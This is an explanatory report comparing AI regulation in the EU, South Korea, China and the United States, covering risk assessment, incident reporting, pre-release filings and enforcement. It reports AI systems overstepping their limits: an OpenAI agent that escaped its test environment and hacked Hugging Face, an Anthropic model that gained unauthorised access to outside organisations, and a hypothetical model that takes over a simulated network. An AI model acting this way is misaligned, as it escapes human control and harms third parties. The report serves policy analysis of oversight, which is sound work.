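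The developer next analyses the risk by studying past attacks, interviewing experts and testing the model, partly with open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. It must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, though a label such as "moderate" is enough. A test might show, for example, that the model takes over a simulated company network in 40% of attempts with its safeguards off.

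To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer sets measurable tiers based mainly on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and models can improve after testing. For example, if the dangerous tier starts at a test score of 50% and the margin is 15 percentage points, the developer must act at 35%. A model that scores 40% would then be too risky to release as it is, though it would pass with a margin of 5 points.

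The developer may continue with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. In this example, the developer trains the model to refuse hacking requests and gives the full version only to vetted security firms. Testers who try to get around the safeguards now succeed in 2% of attempts, and the developer decides to release the model.

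The provider must also protect the model from theft. At a minimum, its defences should withstand a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion, and it includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. Developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

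As with the credit-scoring tool, the company chooses its own limits. The AI Office receives the company's reasoning without having to ask for it, but the report isn't due until the day of release. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to finish. Release doesn't require the office's approval, so the public may start using the model before the office has finished reading the report.

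The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so developers have considerable room to publish nothing. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* overstates this requirement when it praises the Code for making companies publish the summaries.

### Independent evaluation and its exceptions

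The Code normally also requires testing by independent evaluators, who must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through management. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access they should get, which can include the model's internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards. Without such a version, an evaluator might learn only that the safeguards work today, not what happens when someone breaks them.

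One of two exceptions lets a developer skip independent evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other things, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but a model released before the Code's publication can qualify without it, unless there is reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception mostly helps developers whose models are less capable than the most advanced ones.

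The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts. It is easier to abuse, because few outsiders can test for the most dangerous capabilities and a developer on a tight schedule has little reason to search hard. The developer must justify using either exception in its Model Report, but the AI Office may not read that justification until after release.

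The Code also requires developers to give some independent evaluators free access after release. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets specific deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

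| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report analyzing the causes is due within 60 days of the resolution.

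### Who signed, and what signing does

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright rules overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

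The Code is stricter than the wording of Article 55 on independent evaluation, which supports Kaplan's argument. The article requires developers to evaluate their models but does not specify who must run the tests.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code are still bound by the legal duties. Under Article 55, companies that follow neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright. Signatories can point to the Code instead, which saves them work, but following it does not conclusively prove compliance. A harmonised standard would offer more protection because it carries a presumption of compliance.

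### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access. It can then require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives the procedural rules, which came into force on 10 August 2026. They let companies see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

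The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Refusing to give information or access can also lead to a fine.

The office's main limit is probably its size. Pisonero Hernández reported in 2026 that 40 people there worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The experts who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. In July 2026 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced plans to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate AI, especially in cybersecurity, by 2027.

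### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said some developers got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

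By mid-October, OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

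On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

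### Does the Act cover testing before release?

Both incidents happened during testing, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that this exemption clearly rules out enforcement. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

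The wording of the EU's AI Act suggests that its duties for general-purpose models do not cover a model that escapes its developer's control before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. This exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

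The Commission takes a broader view. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

Article 55 also helps the Commission, because it requires developers to deal with systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as its release and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. But this argument works only if the model in question falls under Article 55, which Scannell disputes.

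Whether the AI Act covers a model that is never released may depend on the model. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's account, an internal research model played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face attack. She argues that companies can't assume the Act exempts models they never release. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering models that companies use internally, along with the objections. These readings are more convincing for a model that writes a company's software every day than for one that is only taking a test.

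Scannell's reading is better for an unreleased model under test, because the exemption depends on what the developer was doing and when, not on the harm that followed. The Commission's case is much stronger if any of the models was already on the market, since the exemption covers only work before release.

If Scannell is right, the Act has a serious gap. Developers often test models with safeguards off, so a model may be most dangerous before release. The Code covers the whole life of a model, including development, and both companies signed it. But it is only a way to show compliance with the Act, so breaking a promise in it would not lead to a fine where the Act itself does not apply. The European Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a dispute over a fine against either company would probably reach that court.

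## South Korea: a general AI law with lighter duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's duties for high-risk systems are due to start. It regulates sensitive uses of AI and very large models. An enforcement decree sets details such as the compute threshold for those models. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, has also published guidelines for companies, but Eichen notes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that these are not legally binding.

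Lawmakers also wanted the Act to build up the Korean AI industry. Seventeen of its articles deal with AI technology and industry and only six with companies' duties, according to the list of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). The ministry calls its approach "minimum regulation", according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters.

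Foreign companies must comply if their AI may affect users in Korea. Those without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they had revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million Korean users a day.

### What counts as high-impact AI

The Act defines "high-impact AI" as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in one of ten fields. The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists these fields:

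- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests
- decisions that significantly affect a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and lending
- the main operations of vehicles and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a service
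- student assessment, from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add more fields by decree. Most of the ten already listed have a counterpart in EU law, but the Korean list has no separate entries for migration or the courts. Both are on the EU list, as shown in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025).

An AI system's field depends on what the system is used for, not on the company's industry. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, gives the example of a car-parts maker whose system falls in the hiring field because the company uses it to select job applicants.

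### How a company classifies its system

Article 33 requires companies to check before release whether their system is high-impact. Under the guidelines, a system is high-impact only if it operates in a listed field and poses a significant risk. Companies weigh how serious the harm could be, how often it could happen and how much control people have over the result. Software that corrects spelling in CVs would not qualify, but software that ranks the applicants probably would.

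According to Eichen, a system is generally not high-impact if someone with proper authority examines its output and makes the final decision. Suppose a bank's loan officers spend a minute on each application and follow the credit-scoring tool's recommendation in 998 of 1,000 cases. Their review is probably a formality, so the tool is likely to be high-impact. If they study each file and overrule the tool in 150 cases, the bank has a good argument that the tool isn't high-impact. In the EU, a credit-scoring tool that profiles applicants is high-risk either way.

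The Korean test gives companies a reason to keep people in charge, but human review is a poor safeguard against bias. A loan officer reading one file at a time can't see a gap between ethnic groups like the one in the EU example. Detecting the gap requires a test on thousands of records, and the duties below do not apply to a tool outside the high-impact category.

A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the ministry, but only after doing its own review. It applies online with a description of the service and an overview of the training data. The Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* reports that the draft decree set a 30-day procedure and that a reply can take longer in some cases. The ministry's answer does not bind the courts, so a company could follow it and still lose a lawsuit. A help desk also gives free advice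 but does not decide whether a system is high-impact.

이 advises companies to keep a written record even when they conclude that their system is not high-impact. Without one, they can't prove that they did the review.

### Duties for high-impact AI

Article 34 sets five duties for both developers and deployers. In Korean law, the nearest equivalent of a deployer is a company that offers products or services using another company's AI. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool that counts as high-impact, the guidelines divide the work between the developer and the bank roughly as follows.

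| Duty | Developer of the tool | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Identify and treat risks from design, data and training | Identify and treat risks in its own lending, using complaints and incidents |
| Explanation | Document how the tool works and what data went into it | Explain results to customers and publish how to request an explanation |
| User protection | Test the tool in varied scenarios and build in an emergency stop | Test it in actual use and let customers object or seek redress |
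| Human oversight | Set criteria for when people should step in | Apply those criteria and keep the ability to pause or disable the tool |
| Documentation | Keep records of all these measures for five years | Do the same |

The duty to explain covers the main criteria behind a result and an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. Both companies must also publish the main points of their plans, with the name and contact details of the person responsible for the system. They may leave out trade secrets, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary of the Act and decree by the law firm Shin & Kim.

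If the bank has not materially changed the tool, it can use the developer's measures for the first three duties, though Eichen thinks it must still adapt them to its own lending. The bank remains responsible for oversight and documentation.

Korean law divides duties more evenly between the developer and the businesses that use its tools than EU law, which puts most of them on the developer. This suits lending, because only the bank knows who applies. A Korean bank that tests a lending tool on its own customers might notice if they differ from the people in the developer's test data.

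The Act is weaker on fundamental rights than EU law. Companies only have to "make efforts" to assess how high-impact AI affects those rights, whereas an EU bank must carry out such an assessment before it uses a credit-scoring tool. Korean companies' main incentive to do an assessment is commercial, since public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

### Notice and labels

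Under Article 31, companies must tell users in advance that a product or service relies on high-impact or generative AI. They can do so in the contract, in the manual or on screen. They must also label the output of generative AI, either visibly or with a machine-readable mark such as a watermark. If they use a machine-readable mark, they must still tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content.

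Deepfakes always need a notice that people can recognise. The guidelines require AI-generated video to show a logo throughout, although artistic works may use a less intrusive notice. Companies don't need to give notice or add labels where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

These duties fall on the company that serves the user. In the EU, the developer of an image generator must add the machine-readable mark. A legal expert quoted in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) argues that the EU's approach would work better in Korea too, because model developers have the technical means to add invisible watermarks. A bill before the National Assembly would make developers responsible for the machine-readable mark and service companies for the visible one.

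### Safety duties for the largest models

Article 32 covers a model only if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, uses state-of-the-art technology, and is likely to have widespread and significant effects on people's safety or fundamental rights. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's.

In September 2025 the ministry said that no model in Korea or abroad had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, though it expected some to do so soon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 had passed that level seven months earlier, and some models almost certainly meet the compute condition now. The other two conditions are open to interpretation, and the ministry does not appear to have named any model that meets all three.

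Article 32 applies only if a model meets all three conditions, so it excludes smaller models, however dangerous they are. This weakness will grow as developers make models more capable by using more computation after training. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model that falls below the EU's threshold.

A developer whose model qualifies must manage the model's risks throughout its life, document the risks it identifies, and update that record every quarter. Its risk assessors must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams, but the guidelines, as Eichen describes them, do not require an outside evaluator. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model can take on the same duties.

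The developer must also report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it. It has seven days to describe its initial response and 15 days to report how it resolved the incident. The 24-hour deadline is stricter than any in the EU's Code of Practice, which allows two days even for serious damage to critical infrastructure.

The ministry learns about the model itself much more slowly. Developers must submit documents on their safety measures within three months of determining that a model qualifies. If a developer makes that determination on the day of release, the public could use the model for three months before the ministry receives these documents.

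### What Korea left out of the EU design

Korea adopted the EU's idea of listing sensitive uses and imposes similar duties on risk management, oversight and records, but it did not adopt the EU's bans. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* confirms that the Act prohibits no specific practices, though other laws still apply. An employer that uses software to infer its workers' emotions would normally break the EU's AI Act, but in Korea the main constraints would be privacy and labour law.

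The Act also doesn't require an outside body to assess a system before sale. Companies need only "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance", as ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law* translates it. The paper calls this a significant difference from the EU. It matters less than that suggests for credit scoring and hiring, because developers in the EU assess those systems themselves. The difference is much larger for biometric systems, which may need approval from a notified body in the EU.

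### Fines and the grace period

Companies face fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if they fail to give advance notice, fail to appoint a required local representative or disobey an order from the ministry. A company that breaks its Article 34 duties, for example by having no risk management plan, is first ordered to correct the violation or suspend the activity, and faces a fine only if it disobeys.

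The EU's limit on fines for most breaches by large companies is hundreds of times higher than South Korea's. A Korean fine could also be less than the cost of compliance, since a risk management plan and five years of records could easily cost more than $20,000. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critique of the September 2025 draft decree, describes the law's regulatory functions as largely symbolic. That description fits the fines, but an order to suspend a service could cost a company far more.

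The ministry has hardly used these powers so far. It announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it defers fines and investigates only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties still apply. Lawyers disagree about whether the ministry can issue corrective orders during this period. Eichen writes that it can, while Shin & Kim write that the grace period covers these orders too.

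The grace period ends in January 2027 unless the government extends it. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다* (김, 2026) reports that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for an extension on 8 December 2026, arguing that the ministry had still not finalised its detailed notice on the duties for high-impact AI. In a survey presented in January, only 2% of 101 start-ups said they had a plan and were preparing for the Act, but that figure is too old to show how ready start-ups are now. The missing notice is a better reason to delay fines for the duties it covers, but it does not justify delaying them for a company that never tells its users they are dealing with AI.

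### Vague definitions and weak rights

Companies large and small complain that they can't tell whether the Act covers them. By late September the help desk had received 461 online queries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact status. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, says people can reasonably disagree about what a "significant" effect is. He wants binding law to settle the question rather than a ministry notice.

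The Act mentions lending and hiring, but the lawyer Kang Ji-won said at a seminar in November that it is unclear whether it also covers insurance pricing, automated investing or personnel decisions after hiring (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

In November 2025 the ministry responded by promising clearer criteria, a guidance period and a support centre, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The ministry has since provided guidelines and the support centre. A year later Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee, promised more consistent legislation built around the Act, so that companies could predict the rules and the public could feel safe (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화*). These measures help, but a start-up still can't get an answer that would protect it in court.

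Civil society groups, by contrast, called the regulation "virtually non-existent" when the draft decree came out, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (2025), and critics considered the definition of high-impact AI far too narrow. Article 3 gives people affected by an AI decision the right to ask for a meaningful explanation, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. But Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said at the November seminar that the Act deals inadequately with redress and compensation.

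Kang also pointed out that a bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool could argue it provides loans, not AI, and is therefore neither a developer nor a deployer under the Act. On that reading, the bank would not have to tell applicants about the tool, and they would have little reason to ask for an explanation. Kang did not endorse this reading. Eichen believes the duty to give notice also covers companies that use high-impact AI to provide another service, which fits the purpose of the Act better. But banks can still make the argument until lawmakers or a court rejects it.

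The government's response on rights has been limited. The ministry kept its power to investigate deaths and rights violations during the grace period. Amendments in force since July 2026 strengthen protection for vulnerable groups in impact assessments, but these assessments remain optional in practice. Opposition lawmakers want to go further. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine amendment bills between late June and early August, one of which would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work or manages staff.

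## China: security assessment and filing before public release

Chinese officials normally test a public chatbot before it launches and can delay the launch until they are satisfied. The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other departments in July 2023. South Korean officials do not normally test chatbots before launch, and in the United States federal testing before release is voluntary.

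### Which services need a filing

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, according to AGORA's translation. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A law firm whose staff use a language model to summarise contracts therefore does not need to file.

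Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content such as ethnic hatred, obscenity, false information and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Providers must also take steps to prevent discrimination and must respect privacy, reputation and intellectual property.

Under Article 17, a service needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define this phrase, but it generally covers every chatbot and image generator open to the public, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Public release triggers the requirements regardless of how sensitive the use is or how much compute is involved, so even a weak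 chatbot that writes jokes for the public needs a filing. A model that stays in the laboratory doesn't need one, even if it is far more capable.

Article 17 does not explicitly require companies to file before launch. It refers to older rules on recommendation algorithms, which let companies file up to ten working days after launch. Scholars have disagreed about how the filing works in practice. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms only had to register their assessments, whereas Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they felt a model was safe. Sheehan's account is supported by the lawyers, who described the older algorithm filing as largely a formality and the newer one for generative AI as much harder, with officials testing the model repeatedly.

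### From self-assessment to a filing number

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a city government guide for companies, sets out six steps:

1. The company notifies the CAC's provincial office and gets a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, using the form and a list of assessment points.
3. It assesses the service itself and sets up test accounts.
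4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company changes the documents or the model and tries again. If it passes, the office sends the application to the CAC's national office.
6. The national office reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. A service that passes gets a filing number, and one that fails has to start a new filing.

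The filing documents include a safety assessment report, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the company's test questions. The company must also supply test accounts with and without its added content controls, so officials can see how the model behaves without filtering.

If an app only calls a model that already has a filing, its provider can use a lighter procedure called registration. The provider registers with the local CAC office and does not need a safety assessment report.

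No official account describes what the government's testers ask. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected prohibited content to come first, and some lawyers said the CAC outsourced the tests. Failure isn't really permanent, because a company can adjust its model and reapply, but some may spend a long time doing so.

The Measures set no fines of their own. Authorities apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws specify no penalty, authorities can issue warnings or order corrections. If the company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, local regulators have taken action against services that had not filed.

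### The tests in the national standard

Companies prepare their own assessment using a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It succeeded TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. The standard is a recommendation, but it supports the filing process, so ignoring it would be risky. The full text is in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

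The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health | 9 | 50 | 450 |
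| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, including privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, and the developer decides how to distribute the other 870. The developer then draws at least 1,000 questions at random for each of two checks of the answers, one by people and one by software. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

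Two more question banks test when the model refuses to answer. One has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, all about the first two groups of risks. The other has at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The developer samples at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second, so a developer can't pass by blocking every political topic.

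Developers must update all three banks at least monthly. They must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

A developer may not train a model on a source if more than 5% of the content sampled from it is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

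### A chatbot that passes and one that fails

Suppose two companies test their chatbots with the smallest samples allowed.

| Test | Required | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, checked by people | at least 900 of 1,000 | 940 | 975 |
| Acceptable answers, checked by software | at least 900 of 1,000 | 925 | 968 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | at least 285 of 300 | 288 | 299 |
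| Refusals of questions it should answer | at most 15 of 300 | 9 | 27 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

Chatbot B gives fewer prohibited answers than A but fails because it refuses 9% of the questions it should answer. Its developer could retrain it to refuse less often, and B would still meet the 95% minimum for refusals even if it then answered 14 more of the questions it should refuse.

Chatbot A might still have trouble at the provincial office. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise analysis of the 2024 draft, cites a warning from the Chinese technology company NetEase that provincial offices often expect higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advised developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97% and to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions. Chatbot A's refusal rate was 96%, three refusals short of that target.

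A chatbot can also have a serious fault and still get a high overall pass rate. If a developer writes only the minimum of 20 questions about personal information, a random sample of 1,000 from the bank of 2,000 will contain about ten of them. Chatbot A could reveal someone's personal information in all ten answers, and its pass rate would fall by only one percentage point.

These tests also don't show how well a model handles deliberate attempts to trick it. Bit Wise pointed out that the draft relied on simple questions and answers and didn't require testers to try to get around the safeguards. The final version requires developers to guard against malicious inputs, but the assessor checks this by reading the company's documents and logs. The government's own tests may be tougher, but outsiders can't tell.

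### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing and 955 apps or functions had completed the lighter registration, according to the latest official count, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Completed filings numbered 190 in August 2024. They had reached 439 by the end of June 2025, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), and 988 by the end of June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

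So the procedure has not stopped companies from launching chatbots in large numbers. It is harder to tell how much the procedure has changed those chatbots, because the CAC publishes only successful filings and doesn't report how many applicants had to retrain their models or gave up.

The growth also raises doubts about how thorough the reviews are. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering a full review only for riskier models. In September and October 2026, the CAC completed 133 filings, more than two a day. Only one service changed its filing details in those two months. Developers update their models far more often than that, so most updates probably do not lead to an amended filing. The standard does require companies to repeat their own assessment after an important update.

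### How far the rules reach to severe risks

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns help with building weapons or breaking into computers, although officials could treat such help as "other content prohibited by laws". The 2024 predecessor told developers, without giving further details, to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but the new standard omits that passage.

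Severe risks appear instead in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee behind the standard first published in 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses version 2.0, from September 2025. That version warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. It proposes keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and building in "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It also grades risk by a system's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. This combines the two ways of sorting AI that other governments mostly keep separate.

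The Framework isn't binding, so a company can ignore its circuit breakers and still get a filing number. But Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Some standards on labelling AI content took effect within about a year of the Framework's first version.

The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. This version puts more weight on matching safeguards to the level of risk. An expert quoted in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a system that combines self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical support centre, says China still lacks regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to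 measure the strength of safeguards.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, brought AI into national law for the first time. It calls for ethics rules and stronger risk assessment, which is much less specific than requiring a test for dangerous capabilities. According to the University of Turku post, a trial guideline from April 2026 goes further by requiring government departments to organise expert reviews of high-risk work, such as AI that makes autonomous decisions in safety-critical areas.

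### A safety check or a censorship tool

The best argument for the Chinese procedure is that officials can examine a working model and stop its release. Developers in the EU, by contrast, need no approval to release a general-purpose model. Bit Wise suggests that China could later use the same power against severe risks. The procedure already makes companies look for discrimination and privacy violations before launch, and the limit on refusals keeps chatbots from avoiding every difficult subject.

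Critics can point to the keyword list, which has to cover only the first two groups of risks. The standard calls for twice as many keywords per risk for political and other prohibited content as for discrimination. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy and discrimination as secondary concerns.

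Some of these tests can also penalize accurate answers. One listed risk is "harming the national image", so a chatbot could lose marks for truthfully describing the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. A high score therefore shows that a chatbot follows Chinese content rules, which is only partly the same as being safe.

On the published evidence, the critics are right about the procedure's main purpose, but the power to delay a release could also serve other purposes. Without writing a new law, the government could add questions about weapons and hacking to the standard and have testers try to break the safeguards. Covering models before release would be harder, because the Measures exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. An agent that escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did, would not have needed a filing.

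## United States: voluntary federal testing before release

The United States has no general AI statute, and no federal law requires developers to let officials test a model before release. Several developers allow it voluntarily. In June 2026 President Donald Trump added a second, classified testing process by executive order. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't impose new duties on companies unless an existing law allows it.

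### Older laws that also cover AI

Federal agencies apply their existing laws to AI. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI that counts as a medical device. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating by race or sex and entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, even when the lender uses software to decide. But that law doesn't require the developer of a credit-scoring tool to test it on two groups of borrowers before selling it, as Article 9 of the EU's AI Act will.

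The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as advertising safeguards that don't exist. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. This power mostly applies after a product has reached the public.

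### The NIST framework

The standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It describes four functions, which a bank with a credit-scoring tool might carry out as follows.

| Function | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Assign responsibility and set policies | The bank names an executive who can switch the tool off |
| Map | Describe the system's setting and whom it could harm | Staff note that applicants with short credit histories may get unfairly low scores |
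| Measure | Test and track the risks | Analysts compare how often the tool wrongly rejects people in each ethnic group |
| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks | The bank sends doubtful rejections to a loan officer, or drops the tool |

The steps closely resemble those in Article 9, and the organisation sets its own limits under both. But no authority can demand to see the bank's work under the NIST framework or fine it for skipping a step. Following the framework can still have legal value. Texas, for example, gives companies that follow it a defence against some claims under the state's AI law.

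### Attempts to override state laws

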